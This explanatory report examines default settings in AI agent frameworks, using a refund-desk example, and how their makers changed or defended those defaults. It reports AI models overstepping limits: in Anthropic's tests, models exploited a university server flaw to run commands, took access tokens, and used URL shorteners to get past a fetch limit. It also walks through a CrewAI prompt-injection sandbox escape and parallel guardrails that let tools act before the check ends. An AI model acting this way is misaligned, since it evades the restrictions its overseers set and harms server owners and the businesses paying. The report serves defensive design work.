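Failures other than a broken guardrail can also interrupt a run. A tool can return an error, the agents can keep working long after they should have finished, the conversation can grow too long for the model to read, or the program that runs the agents can crash. The framework then has to stop, try again, or carry on with what it has. None of the defaults below sends the problem to a person. When a framework stops, it raises an error in the developer's program, and the shop's employee hears about it only if the developer wrote code to pass it on.

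### When a tool returns an error

Suppose the payer agent calls issue_refund with a mistyped order number, and the shop's system returns an error because the order doesn't exist. The framework can end the run with an error, which programmers call failing fast, or pass the error text to the model as the tool's result. With the error text, the model can usually correct the number and call the tool again without the customer noticing.

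Version 0.8.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK for Python, from February 2026, changed the default for handling failures in tools from local MCP servers. Previously, such a failure made the whole run fail. According to OpenAI, the default can now return an error message that the model reads. Developers who want the old behaviour have to set failure_error_function to None in the agent's MCP configuration. A setting on an individual server overrides the agent's, so a payment server with its own setting could still send errors to the model after a developer changes the agent's.

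A fault and a refusal look much alike to a model. "Order not found" and "refund exceeds the amount owed" both arrive as a line of text after a failed call, and a model trying to finish its task may treat both as obstacles. If a check rejects the $400 refund, the paying agent might try two refunds of $200, or use a tool that issues store credit. If it has a shell, it might look for the payment key.

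Anthropic found its own models doing this sort of thing on real websites, and reported it on 9 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* relates that the company calls most of the behaviour persistence: Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. In the clearest case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool during an evaluation. It then proceeded as follows:

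1. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file requested.
2. It used the script to copy files, including the script's own code.
3. In that code it found a flaw that let it run commands on the server.
4. It used the flaw to complete the calculations.

Nobody had attacked the model or told it to break into anything. It had a calculation to finish and an error in the way.

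Other cases were smaller. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file behind a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money. Several models used free URL shorteners to get around a length limit on Anthropic's fetch tools, a limit that exists partly to block injection attacks. The last case is the closest to the refund desk, because the models were getting past a safety restriction in a tool their own developer had built.

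Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. These are individual cases from the company's evaluations and internal use, not from customers' agents, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often a payer would behave this way. But training may be part of the cause. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions. A model that learned to do this in training would do it in any framework.

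Anthropic cut live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It also built detection and blocking tools, which stopped all the reported cases in its tests. That is encouraging, but the tests were easy because the company already knew about those cases.

Stopping the run on every error would prevent the next attempt, but it would also end a run over a typing mistake. For refunds, it makes more sense for the tool to return "order not found" to the model, but stop the run when the order check refuses a payment. The framework can't make this distinction by default, because only the shop's code defines which errors are refusals.

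### How a retry pays $800

Some errors, such as a dropped connection or a briefly busy database, go away if the program tries again. CrewAI's documentation from June 2026 says that its agents retry up to two times after an error by default. Retrying is harmless when the agent is looking up an order, since reading a record twice changes nothing.

A payment is different, because a missing reply doesn't mean that the payment failed. Suppose, for once, that the shop really does owe the customer $400:

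1. The payer calls issue_refund for $400.
2. The payment company sends the money.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation gets back, and the tool reports a timeout.
4. The framework retries, and the payer calls issue_refund again.
5. The payment company receives what looks like a new request and sends another $400.

The customer now has $800, and every component did what its makers intended. If the confirmation is lost again and the framework uses its remaining retry, the total reaches $1,200.

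Setting CrewAI's retry limit to zero removes only one source of the repeated call. If the framework passes the timeout to the model, the model may call the tool again. The function behind issue_refund may contain its own retry loop, and the shop's program may restart a failed run from the beginning. Developers can find it hard to be sure they have found every source, so the better protection is to block duplicates in the system that pays the refund.

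The usual method is a unique request key, also known as an idempotency key. It works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the shop's code creates a key for this refund, for example "order 1182, refund 1", and stores it.
2. The code sends the key along with the payment request.
3. The payment company has no record of the key, so it pays and stores the result under it.
4. The reply gets lost, and something repeats the call with the same key.
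5. The payment company finds the key and returns the stored result without paying.

If every retry uses the same key, the shop pays the $400 only once. If the function or the model generates a new key for each attempt, the payment company pays again. If the key is just the order number, a customer who returns two items from one order gets a refund only for the first. Payment companies may also delete old keys, so a run that someone resumes after a long weekend could trigger a second refund.

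Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate can require such a key from trusted code. None of the frameworks' retry settings requires one, and a framework could hardly generate one itself, because it can't tell a repeated refund from a second legitimate one. But it could let developers mark a tool as unsafe to repeat, then exclude that tool from automatic retries. A key wouldn't prevent the refund caused by the white text, but it would ensure that the shop loses the $400 only once.

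### When a run goes on too long

Agents can get stuck in a loop. For example, a planner agent may ask a reader agent for a clearer summary, get the same one back, and ask again. Most frameworks limit such loops, but they differ in what they count toward the limit.

| Framework | Version and date | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Python 0.16.0, 2026 | 10 turns | Raises an error |
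| CrewAI | Documentation of June 2026, and of version 1.15.11 | 20 or 25 iterations | The agent gives its best answer |
| LangGraph | Python 1.2.24, 20 November 2026 | 25 steps, possibly 1,000 | Raises an error |
| Google ADK | Python, 2025 releases | 500 model calls | Raises an error |
| AutoGen group chat | 0.7.5 | None | Continues |

AutoGen is the most permissive. In version 0.7.5, a group chat runs until it meets a termination condition that the developer has to supply, such as a maximum number of messages, a time limit or a particular word in a message. Without one, a planner that never accepts a reader's output will keep the conversation going, and the charges growing, until somebody notices.

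OpenAI's default limit of ten turns is the tightest in the table. According to NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, version 0.16.0 keeps this default but lets developers remove the limit by setting max_turns to None. Removing it gives OpenAI's framework the same behaviour as AutoGen.

LangGraph's default recursion limit is harder to establish. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, in a copy from July 2026, calls 25 "the LangGraph default ceiling". LangChain's *recursion_limit*, from August, also gives 25, but for a setting that several LangChain libraries share. LangChain's *Config* gives the same number for the JavaScript SDK. In an undated forum thread, *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*, a developer quotes the line of LangGraph's code that sets the limit. The line reads an environment variable and uses 25 if the variable isn't set, so whoever runs the server can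 change the limit without editing the program.

LangGraph for Python, however, reportedly raised its own default recursion limit to 1,000 in version 1.0.6, and a shared setting of 25 wouldn't rule that out. The code has changed since at least some of these descriptions were written. NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.1.4* lists a fix for a "default sentinel collision" in the recursion limit, apparently meaning that the library had confused a value chosen by the developer with its marker for an unset limit. The newest version in Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) is 1.2.24, from 20 November. A default of 25 looks right for JavaScript and is the better documented figure for Python, but Python developers shouldn't rely on either number without setting it.

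A simple LangChain agent uses about two steps per round, one for the model and one for the tools, so a limit of 25 steps allows about 12 rounds and a limit of 1,000 allows about 500. A payer stuck in a loop that issued one $400 refund per round, with no request key, would cost the shop $4,800 under the lower limit and $200,000 under the higher one.

Even that understates the problem, because a round can contain many tool calls. In the forum post *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer, nirgi, described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished comfortably under a limit of 50. Another forum member read the source code and explained that LangGraph counts a batch of parallel tool calls as a single step. A limit on steps or turns therefore stops an endless loop eventually, but it doesn't cap the number of refunds. LangChain's separate opt-in limits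 on model calls and tool calls suit that purpose better.

Safety checks can use up the step limit too. In the JavaScript version, each check that runs before or after a model call adds a step to every round. By the formula in the same thread, an agent with one of each gets about 6 rounds out of 25 steps, half as many as without them. A developer who adds checks and then sees errors will probably raise the limit, and may well raise it a lot. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* first advises developers to look for an accidental loop, but its example of a higher limit is 1,000.

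Setting a very low limit doesn't always work. One LangChain component rejects any value under 25, on the grounds that it would break valid runs, and uses the next configured value or the default instead. A cautious developer who set the limit to 10 would get a looser limit than they asked for.

None of these counters measures time, so if the payment company's server accepts a call and never answers, the run stays at turn three and no turn limit will end it. CrewAI has a time limit setting, max_execution_time, but it is off by default. Its optional planning feature has no default limit on attempts, so an agent using it keeps revising its plan until it is ready. A time limit is also risky because it can interrupt the payer after the money has gone out but before the confirmation arrives, which is the situation that produces the $800.

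### The best answer after 20 rounds

CrewAI's *Agents* page from June gives an iteration limit of 20, while its *Customize Agents* page for version 1.15.11 gives 25 and repeats that figure in a code sample. The difference rarely matters, and it is less important than what the agent does when it reaches the limit.

When a run reaches its step limit, LangGraph raises an error, which LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes as a protection against infinite loops. CrewAI instead requires the agent to give its best answer. This is sensible for the work in most of CrewAI's examples. If a research agent has read 18 articles and can't find the nineteenth, a report based on those 18 is much more useful than an error message, and someone will read the report before acting on it.

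At the refund desk, the same default can lead to a payment even though the order lookup failed. Suppose the order database is down, and the planner tries 20 times to find the order and fails each time. It must now answer, and its only information about the refund is the reader's sentence that $400 is due. A careful model would answer that it couldn't verify the claim, but the instruction to give a best answer makes a model more likely to write "Refund $400".

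The payer receives this answer with no sign that the planner ran out of attempts, unless the planner mentioned it. The same two-word answer can come from the order record or from 20 failed lookups. If the framework had raised an error, the payer would never have started.

A task guardrail on the planner's answer would prevent this if it rejects the answer when the database is unavailable. Asking the planner for a structured answer with a field for the order record it used would also help, as long as ordinary code checks the field, because a model that has to answer can invent the field's contents as easily as it can invent a sentence.

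Stopping with an error can also lose work. nirgi wanted to stop an agent before it hit LangGraph's limit, because the error discards the partial answer unless the developer has arranged to keep it. The advice on the forum was to use a limit that ends the run cleanly, or to save the state and read it back afterwards. However, a run that ends cleanly looks complete to later programs, a point made in the reply about a custom 30-second deadline. That is fine in a chat window, but if the next step is a payment, the developer would need to record that the run ended early.

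### When the conversation no longer fits

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The instructions, emails, tool results and earlier answers all have to fit in it. A refund desk that works through a morning's emails in one conversation could fill even a large window, especially if each order lookup returns pages of data.

When an agent's history exceeds the model's context window, CrewAI summarises it and carries on by default. The setting that controls this, respect_context_window, is on in the June 2026 documentation. If the developer turns it off, CrewAI stops with an error and someone has to change the input or the approach. The *Customize Agents* page instead describes the default as a "sliding context window", which normally means dropping the oldest text rather than summarising it. Both methods lose some of the earlier detail.

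CrewAI assures developers that the summary retains key information, but it can't really know that, because what counts as key depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the planner looked up the order early in the morning and found that the shop owed nothing. Forty emails later the history overflows, and the summary reads "Reviewed order 1182; customer asks about parcel and $400 refund." That is a fair summary of the conversation, but it omits the one fact that would have stopped the payment and the wording that showed where the $400 came from. A summary could just as easily omit the record that the payer had already issued a refund, and the planner might then order a second one.

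An attacker may be able to cause this by attaching a very long document to a customer email. The document uses up much of the context window, and its text is part of what CrewAI summarises. Nobody seems to have tested this attack against CrewAI.

CrewAI warns that it is summarising, but it recommends turning on detailed logging, which is off by default, to watch how the agent manages its context. A developer who keeps the defaults will probably not notice that the planner has been working from a summary.

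The documentation recommends stopping instead of summarising for legal and medical tasks, code review, and financial analysis "where accuracy is paramount". One of its samples, a code security auditor, turns summarising off and cuts the retries to one so that it fails quickly. It recommends summarising, the default, for research, long conversations and prototypes. By that advice, the refund desk should stop, because a wrong figure there costs money.

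The division is reasonable, and CrewAI deserves credit for spelling it out, but developers have to read a long page to learn which category they fall into. The library cannot detect that an agent called "Payer" does financial work. If it stopped by default, a developer with a research agent would see an error and find the setting within minutes. Under the present default, a developer with a refund desk sees nothing wrong and may find the setting only after a bad payment.

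There are other alternatives besides stopping. CrewAI suggests keeping large material outside the conversation and having the agent look up the parts it needs. The shop could start a new conversation for each email and have the code inside issue_refund read the amount owed from the order record when it makes the payment. Anything missing from the summary then wouldn't matter much.

### When the program crashes

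If the server restarts while the payer is working, a run that exists only in memory disappears. The framework won't retry or report it, because the framework crashed too. The shop may not know whether the $400 went out. If an employee reruns the same email from the beginning, the refund desk could pay the $400 twice.

Saved state is meant for recovering from failures. LangGraph stores a snapshot after each step, containing the messages so far and the fields of the shared state, such as a refund amount. It does this only if the developer has attached a storage component, so saved state is off by default in a self-hosted program. If a run hits the step limit, the developer can also raise the limit and continue from a snapshot.

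A snapshot doesn't reliably show whether the payment happened. If the crash came after the payment company sent the money but before LangGraph saved the step, the latest snapshot shows the refund as still due. The resumed run makes it again, and the shop is back at $800 unless the request key was saved in the state before the payer started.

Stored snapshots also need protecting. Express Computer reported in 2026 that researchers at the security company Check Point had found flaws in LangGraph's storage that an attacker could combine to run code on the server. The attack worked on self-hosted systems that used SQLite or Redis and let user input reach the function that retrieves past states. LangChain has patched the flaws in LangGraph 1.0.10, langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 and langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2. They did not affect its managed platform, which uses PostgreSQL.

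## How makers changed or defended their defaults

A default that has never changed is hard to interpret. A framework may run tools without approval because its makers compared the options and preferred that one, or because the first version worked that way and nobody has questioned it since. When makers change a default, or refuse to, they have had to compare at least two behaviours, and they have often written down their reasons. Changing a default also breaks some programs that relied on the old value, so makers usually need a reason to do it.

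A reason that someone wrote down at the time is better evidence than a guess from the setting alone, but published reasons can be incomplete. A release note may reduce a long internal argument to one line, and people explaining a decision to their users tend to pick the reasons those users will like.

### AutoGen moves code into a container

Before AutoGen 0.2.8, the agent that stood in for the user ran any code the other agents wrote directly on the machine running AutoGen. On 23 January 2024, Microsoft changed the default of the use_docker setting to True. From then on, AutoGen started a Docker container, ran the code in it and shut the container down. If AutoGen was already running inside a container, it ran the code there.

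Microsoft gave safety as the reason. It wrote that people, especially new users, could easily overlook the risk of running generated code on their own machines.

Microsoft called the new Docker default a breaking change. A developer who had never installed Docker could upgrade and get an error from a program that had worked the day before. To fix this, the developer could start Docker, turn off code execution for an agent, or go back to running code locally, either for individual agents or for all of them with the environment variable AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER. The variable is convenient, but it doesn't appear in the program, so a colleague reviewing the code would assume that the container was still in use.

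Microsoft accepted that many people don't worry about running code locally when they first try AutoGen. Its stated aim was fairly modest. It wanted them to know that code would run locally and to think about the consequences. An error suits that aim because nobody can miss it.

The agents still ran code by default. A stricter change would have turned code execution off until the developer asked for it, but much of AutoGen's usefulness came from running code. In Microsoft's own example, the user asks for a chart of two companies' share prices, and the agents write and run a program to produce it. Microsoft kept that working but asked users to install Docker.

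AutoGen's rewrite partly relaxed the Docker requirement. On a server without Docker, version 0.2.8 would stop a program, but the newer version can fall back to running the same generated code directly on the host.

### CrewAI removes its code tool

CrewAI also used Docker to run generated code, but it handled a missing Docker differently. Code execution was off by default. If a developer had turned it on and the tool couldn't reach Docker, the tool ran the code in SandboxPython instead of raising an error. SandboxPython is a restricted Python environment that blocks a list of modules from loading.

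The list had a hole in it. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes the problem, which Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata had reported. CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. CrewAI had left out ctypes, a module that lets Python code call functions written in C, and such calls can get around restrictions that apply only to Python. An attack could go like this:

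1. An attacker gets an instruction to the agent through prompt injection.
2. The agent writes a program that loads ctypes.
3. Docker isn't available, so the tool runs the program in SandboxPython.
4. The program uses ctypes to escape the sandbox and run code on the server.

CERT/CC published the advisory on 30 March 2026, about twelve weeks after notifying CrewAI. It described four flaws and attributed three of them to improper default configuration. Two of the flaws were in other tools and let an attacker read files on the server or make the server fetch addresses on the internal network. An attacker who combined them could steal credentials, which at the refund desk might include the payment key.

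CrewAI at first partly defended the design. It told CERT/CC that Docker was the primary environment, that its documentation described the fallback, and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. But it conceded that users might expect isolation throughout and that a silent fallback could give them less. It planned to add ctypes to the blocked list and said it was considering an option to fail closed.

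By 20 May CrewAI had gone much further, telling CERT/CC that it had removed the code tool, including the Docker sandbox and the fallback, and that current releases fixed all four flaws. Removing the tool is more reliable than extending the list of blocked modules, since a blocklist works only if it includes every dangerous module. For the two flaws in other tools, CrewAI added central checks on file paths and web addresses. Developers can turn these checks off with an environment variable.

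Little of this appears in CrewAI's changelog. The entry for version 1.14.0 lists the removal under "Refactoring", a heading programmers normally use for tidying code without changing what it does, and lists the new protections for paths and addresses as bug fixes. The entry for an earlier test release, 1.11.0rc1, lists a fix for a sandbox escape in the code interpreter, but the changelog doesn't connect it to the removal. CrewAI made that connection explicit only in its statement to CERT/CC, where it gave the removal as its response to the two sandbox flaws.

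CrewAI has removed its Code Interpreter tool and directs its users to outside sandbox services such as E2B and Modal. Those developers now have to choose a supplier, connect it and decide whether their data may leave their company's servers. In August 2026, CrewAI's *Code Interpreter* page still opened with a description of the tool as running code in a "secure, isolated environment", directly above the notice of its removal.

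### Microsoft makes its file tools ask first

Microsoft Agent Framework has ready-made tools that let an agent read, search, save and delete files in a chosen folder. On 18 June 2026, the contributor westey-m proposed that these tools should require a person's approval by default (westey-m, 2026, *Python*). Most had previously used "never_require".

The pull request, a proposed change to the code, lists two reasons. The first is safety, because an agent could change the stored files without any oversight from the program running it. The second is that the change would make it possible to demonstrate the framework's new code for handling approvals with file access.

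The proposal was still open on 19 June, but the change evidently went in soon afterwards. Ten days later, Microsoft's *Agent Harness* (2026) described the default as requiring approval for every file call, even a read, and gave instructions for both .NET and Python. Its author, Wes Steyn, restated the default when a reader asked about sandboxing.

Microsoft clearly expected people to find the new default annoying. The framework therefore includes a rule that automatically approves reading, listing and searching, while saving and deleting still need a person's approval. Developers have to add this rule themselves, and can add others. When the model requests a file operation, the framework tries the rules in order and allows the call as soon as one returns true. If none does, the request goes to a person. Microsoft argues that constant prompts for harmless reads make it harder to notice a dangerous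 call, which fits the evidence on approval fatigue. In September, Microsoft was still promising to teach developers to approve safe calls automatically, in its announcement of a live lesson, *Working With Your Data, Safely* (2026).

The default is stricter than the set-up in Microsoft's tutorial. It requires approval for everything, while the tutorial's set-up allows reading without approval. That carries some risk. If the refund desk saved customers' attachments as files, the agent could open a malicious one without anyone's approval, although it would still need approval to delete the shop's records afterwards.

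The change can't have disrupted many existing users, because the old default was only a few weeks old. The pull request that added the Python file tools, also titled *Python* (2026), dates from around 26 May. A program running unsupervised overnight would now stop at its first file and wait for an answer, but the ready-made rule prevents this for file reads.

The new default covers only Microsoft's file tools, so a developer still has to mark a function such as issue_refund. Microsoft knows what its own delete tool does but can't know what a developer's function does, which is a fair reason to treat them differently. It could also have concluded that an unknown function deserves more caution than a known one.

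### OpenAI keeps its guardrails parallel

OpenAI's Agents SDK still runs input guardrails alongside the agent by default, despite repeated requests to change this. As a result, a tool can finish running before the guardrail triggers.

On 29 March 2025, when the framework was at version 0.0.7, rach (2025) proposed in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* that the agent should not start until its input guardrails had finished running. In the example, an agent with access to a file system had a guardrail that forbids deleting files, but the agent could delete a file before the guardrail check finished.

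A maintainer, rm-openai, closed the proposal three days later, saying the behaviour was intended and documented. Anyone who wanted the check to finish first could run it in ordinary code and start the agent only if it passed, which takes about three lines. When rach asked why, the maintainer cited latency. If the guardrail passes, the agent has already made progress, and running both at once is much faster than running them in sequence.

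This is a good argument for the model's work, which the framework can discard, but a weaker one for tool calls. The maintainer described what happens when the guardrail passes, but rach was worried that a tool might already have deleted the file by the time the guardrail was triggered. A user of version 0.1.0 later reported the same behaviour as a bug because they had expected a triggered guardrail to prevent any tool calls.

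In October 2025, another contributor proposed a narrower change, in which the model would still start at once but tools would wait until the guardrail had finished. In the earlier refund desk example, the guardrail takes 900 milliseconds, the model takes 450 to request a refund, and the refund takes 150.

| Design | An improper refund | A legitimate refund completes at |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in parallel (the default) | Goes out at 600 ms | 600 ms |
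| Only tools wait (the October proposal) | Never goes out | 1,050 ms |
| The whole agent waits | Never goes out | 1,500 ms |

By these figures, the proposal would have given the same protection as making the whole agent wait, with half the delay. An agent that answered without using tools would not have been delayed.

A maintainer declined the patch, writing that this was "not the behavioral change we want to have". The patch also had a technical defect, so the maintainers could not have accepted it unchanged. There was also a reasonable case against the idea itself, because it would have changed every existing program that combined a guardrail with tools, including the many whose tools only look things up. An agent checking a delivery date would have had to wait for the guardrail, even though the lookup could do no harm, because the framework cannot distinguish a lookup from a refund.

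A later proposal succeeded by leaving the default unchanged. The contributor RVV-karma added a parameter, run_in_parallel, which developers can set to False to make the agent wait for the check. OpenAI released it in version 0.6.0 in November 2025 and kept parallel execution as the default to limit latency. Existing programs worked as before, and developers who needed a blocking check no longer had to build one themselves. Developers who didn't know about the parameter still got the behaviour that had surprised rach.

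OpenAI has since changed its advice more than its code. Its 2026 guide introduces input guardrails under the heading "Add a blocking guardrail" and recommends them for a quick check before work that is expensive or has side effects. This is close to what rach had asked for.

### OpenAI condenses the handoff history, then stops

Version 0.6.0 also changed a default, but the change lasted only about two months. Before that release, an agent that took over a conversation received the earlier messages as separate items. Version 0.6.0 packed them into a single message.

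The change began in October 2025 with a pull request from jhills20 (2025), whose first description said the summary would be sent in the developer role. OpenAI's models give messages in that role more authority than user messages, so a summary of the refund desk's email could have given the hidden $400 instruction the developer's authority when it reached the payer. The released version used the assistant role. The maintainer's review before that switch covered other matters, such as where the setting belonged in the code and the need to announce a breaking change.

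OpenAI said in its release notes that it made the change because it had evaluated the new behaviour and thought it worked better, but it gave no figures. It advised developers to test their own agents before upgrading. In its changelog, OpenAI added that the next agent would get "a concise, predictable recap".

The recap was less concise than planned. Soon after the merge on 17 November, the user alexmojaki posted a small test in which one agent fetched a random number and handed over to a second, which had to double it. The second agent received the recap, followed by the tool call, the number and the handoff again as separate items. Only the user's request was not repeated. Another user noticed the input had grown, but assumed this was intentional and was happy with the results. At a refund desk where the reader fetched the email with a tool and then handed over, the payer would have received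 the white text twice.

In December, DanieleMorotti (2025) tried to remove the duplication. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, automatically reviewed the patch and found that it would also drop the handoff from the saved session history. If the shop later investigated a bad refund, it would find no record of the reader passing control to the payer. DanieleMorotti agreed that the problem needed fixing and asked for suggestions, but none came. After ten days without activity, a bot marked the patch as stale.

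Version 0.7.0, released around January 2026, turned the condensed history off by default. OpenAI's release notes list this as a fix for a reported issue, without further explanation. According to the documentation, the feature will stay off by default until it is stable, so OpenAI seems to have reversed the default because of stability, and probably also to keep existing programs compatible. OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for turning the feature on or off, although both changes affected how well a receiving agent could distinguish a customer's words from another agent's.

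Developers who kept upgrading had to adapt to the recap in 0.6.0 if their agents relied on separate messages, then set nest_handoff_history to True in 0.7.0 if they had come to rely on the recap. OpenAI does warn that the framework is evolving rapidly and that any change to the middle version number may break existing code.

### CrewAI turns delegation off

In September 2024, CrewAI released version 0.60.0 with a note that included the line "Delegation is now disabled by default" but gave no reason for the change.

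In version 0.28.8, CrewAI had delegation on by default so that the most suitable agent would handle each task, according to documentation that Julian quotes in *L3*, a post on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI. The best clue to why CrewAI later turned it off is the rest of the release note for the change. The release that turned delegation off also replaced the code that runs the agents, revised the built-in prompts and turned on automatic handling of overlong conversations. The note separately lists "Overall reliability and quality of results". CrewAI may have turned delegation off because agents kept passing work back and forth, a problem it warns about elsewhere, but it doesn't connect the two in the note or mention security.

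While following a lesson on customer support, Julian noticed that CrewAI had changed its default for delegation. In the course notebook, agents could delegate by default, and in the video the quality-assurance agent asks the support agent for more information. The current documentation gave the opposite default, so Julian compared the old source code with the current version and traced the change to 0.60.0. Julian wrote that it felt like a major change, though CrewAI's developers had not treated it as one.

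The lesson still worked because it installed the old version. On 0.60.0, the same code would have created a quality-assurance agent without the tools for asking questions. AutoGen's users got an error when their default changed, but this code would probably have run without one, and its answers might just have been a little worse.

CrewAI was slow to update its documentation. A page on customising agents notes that delegation is "now" off, but mentions only the benefits of turning it back on, which it lists as collaborative problem-solving and efficiency. The change probably also explains the page's mislabelled example. The example most likely turned delegation off originally, and someone later changed the value to suit the new default without updating the heading.

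### The reasons sorted

| Stated reason | Default | Version and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AutoGen: where code runs | 0.2.8, January 2024 | From the host to Docker |
| Safety, and easier demonstration | Microsoft Agent Framework: file tools | June 2026 | From mostly no approval to approval |
| Safety, but only in the advisory | CrewAI: built-in code execution | 1.14.0, by May 2026 | Removed |
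| Speed | OpenAI Agents SDK: input guardrails | 0.6.0, November 2025 | Parallel kept, blocking added as an option |
| Output quality | OpenAI Agents SDK: handoff history | 0.6.0, November 2025 | From separate messages to a recap |
| Stability, probably compatibility too | OpenAI Agents SDK: handoff history | 0.7.0, around January 2026 | Back to separate messages |
| None | CrewAI: delegation | 0.60.0, September 2024 | From on to off |

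The table's labels are less clear-cut than they look. CrewAI's removal of its code tool would count as having no stated reason if the changelog were the only record. Turning delegation off reduced what an agent could do to other agents, whatever the motive, so a default can become safer even if nobody gives safety as the reason. Some changes also have two reasons that are hard to separate. For example, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code and argued that it was both less disruptive and better at catching dangerous commands.

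All three safety changes affected tools that the makers had written themselves. Microsoft and CrewAI could see what a code runner or a delete function might do, and a security researcher had shown CrewAI. The guardrail default that OpenAI defended for its speed mostly matters for tools that developers write, such as issue_refund. OpenAI's maintainers could not know whether a given tool would look up a parcel or send $400.

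## Do defaults show that builders put performance before safety?

Anyone who has followed the $400 through these settings may suspect that the makers of orchestration frameworks care more about agents finishing their work than about what the agents do. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Most defaults favour uninterrupted completion.
2. The makers chose those defaults knowingly.
3. A safer default was available, at a cost in speed or convenience.
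4. Choosing the cheaper option reveals what the makers value more.

The conclusion depends on all four. If most defaults are permissive but nobody deliberately chose them, they are at most evidence of neglect. If the makers chose them but stricter defaults would have protected nobody, the choice is not evidence that the makers care too little about safety.

### Do most defaults favour uninterrupted completion?

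In the table, "restrictive" means the framework withholds something or stops unless the developer changes the setting. "Permissive" means it lets the agents carry on, and "absent" means no control applies until the developer adds one. A dash means there is no clear evidence. The permissions column covers only which tools an agent starts with, and the failure column covers only runs that go on too long.

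| Framework | Version and date | Permissions | Trust | Approval | Automatic checks | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.7.5, as tested in 2026 | Restrictive | Permissive | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| CrewAI | 1.15 and documentation, May–November 2026 | Restrictive | Mixed | Permissive | Absent | Permissive |
| LangGraph | Python 1.2, 2026 | Restrictive | Absent | Absent | Absent | Restrictive |
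| OpenAI Agents SDK | Python 0.13.0–0.16.0, 2026 | Restrictive | Permissive | Permissive | Absent | Restrictive |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Python, 2026 | Restrictive | — | Permissive, except file tools | — | — |
| Google ADK | Python, 2025–2026 | Restrictive | — | Permissive | Absent | Restrictive |
| Strands Agents | 2026 documentation | Restrictive | Permissive | Absent | — | — |
| Claude Agent SDK | Claude Code v2.1.302, November 2026 | Permissive | — | Restrictive | — | — |

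The defaults for running tools do show that builders put performance before safety. Seven of the eight frameworks run ordinary tool calls without asking anyone, and none is known to check them automatically unless the developer adds a check. The defaults for which tools an agent has do not show this, since nearly every framework starts an agent with none. But that is weak evidence of caution, because a library can't anticipate the tools each application needs, such as issue_refund for a shop. If the permissions column covered checks on the arguments of a call, AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph would all be marked "absent".

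Several other defaults are restrictive. AutoGen 0.2 (2023–2024) asked for human input at every turn. CrewAI has had delegation off by default since version 0.60.0 (September 2024). The code tool in AG2 1.x (2026) won't run until the developer chooses where to execute the code. There are too many of these defaults to dismiss as accidents, but of the current frameworks in the table, only the Claude Agent SDK would hold back the refund.

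### Did the makers choose these defaults knowingly?

The default for OpenAI's input guardrails is the clearest case of a deliberate choice. In March 2025, a user explained how a tool could finish before the guardrail did. A maintainer declined to change the default, citing latency.

Most defaults have no such record. LangGraph's shared state has no field for where a fact came from, and there is no sign that anyone proposed one and was overruled. A maker may also regret a permissive default but keep it because changing it would break thousands of programs. Warnings in the documentation don't show what the makers knew when they chose a default. Strands Agents' makers call unrestricted access to the host a serious security risk, but they may have learned this after they chose the default.

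New frameworks are better evidence, because their makers have fewer existing programs to keep working. Microsoft Agent Framework reached version 1.0 in April 2026. Its makers had already built an approval feature, and they tell developers in their sample code to require approval in production, yet tools run without approval unless a developer changes the setting. Some users were moving from older Microsoft libraries and may have expected tools to run immediately, but the default still looks like a knowing choice.

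Other redesigns mixed safer and riskier defaults. AG2's July 2026 redesign has a shell tool that runs on the host by default, alongside the code tool, which does not. Strands' replacement tools, from after September 2026, dropped the confirmation prompts but also no longer let the model choose which servers to connect to.

Microsoft says it uses the permissive setting in its tutorial to keep the sample code short, and this may also partly explain the default. In the tutorial's complete example, the loop that handles approvals takes about twenty lines, while running the agent takes one. If approval were the default, a newcomer who copied the shortest example and asked about the weather in Amsterdam would get an approval request instead of a forecast, and might well conclude that the library was broken.

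That would be for beginners' convenience, which is different from making agents faster or better at their tasks. "Performance" in the argument has to cover convenience, speed and task quality, and a builder might care a lot about one and little about the others.

### What would a safer default have cost?

Safety defaults differ greatly in how much delay and work they add. Making the agent wait for a guardrail delays every legitimate request. Requiring approval for every refund takes hours of an employee's day. Checking a credential outside the model takes microseconds, as Dantuluri and Sundi measured, but somebody has to write the policy first.

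A less burdensome option is to have no default. Microsoft could have required developers to write "always_require" or "never_require" beside each tool before a program would start. A refund desk with five tools would need five short settings, with no delay when the agents run. Many developers would paste "never_require" everywhere, but they would at least have seen the choice, which is roughly what Microsoft wanted when it moved AutoGen's code into Docker in 2024. Any of the makers could probably have required this choice.

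Researchers have also tried asking people for confirmation less often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite RTBAS, a research system that asks only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments, it prevented every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 production systems they surveyed had adopted it by April 2026. The experiments suggest that builders have options between asking about every action and asking about none, though a good laboratory result doesn't oblige anyone to ship the method as a default.

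For some defaults, safety and cost point the same way, and these can't show which one the maker cared about. Turn limits are the best example. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, studied what they call infinite agentic loops, in which an agent keeps calling models or tools with no effective limit. One was in Bisheng, an open-source project, in code that connects to models from the company Moonshot:

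1. The code sends the conversation to the model.
2. If the model asks for a web search, the code adds the request and a result to the conversation.
3. It sends the longer conversation back to the model.
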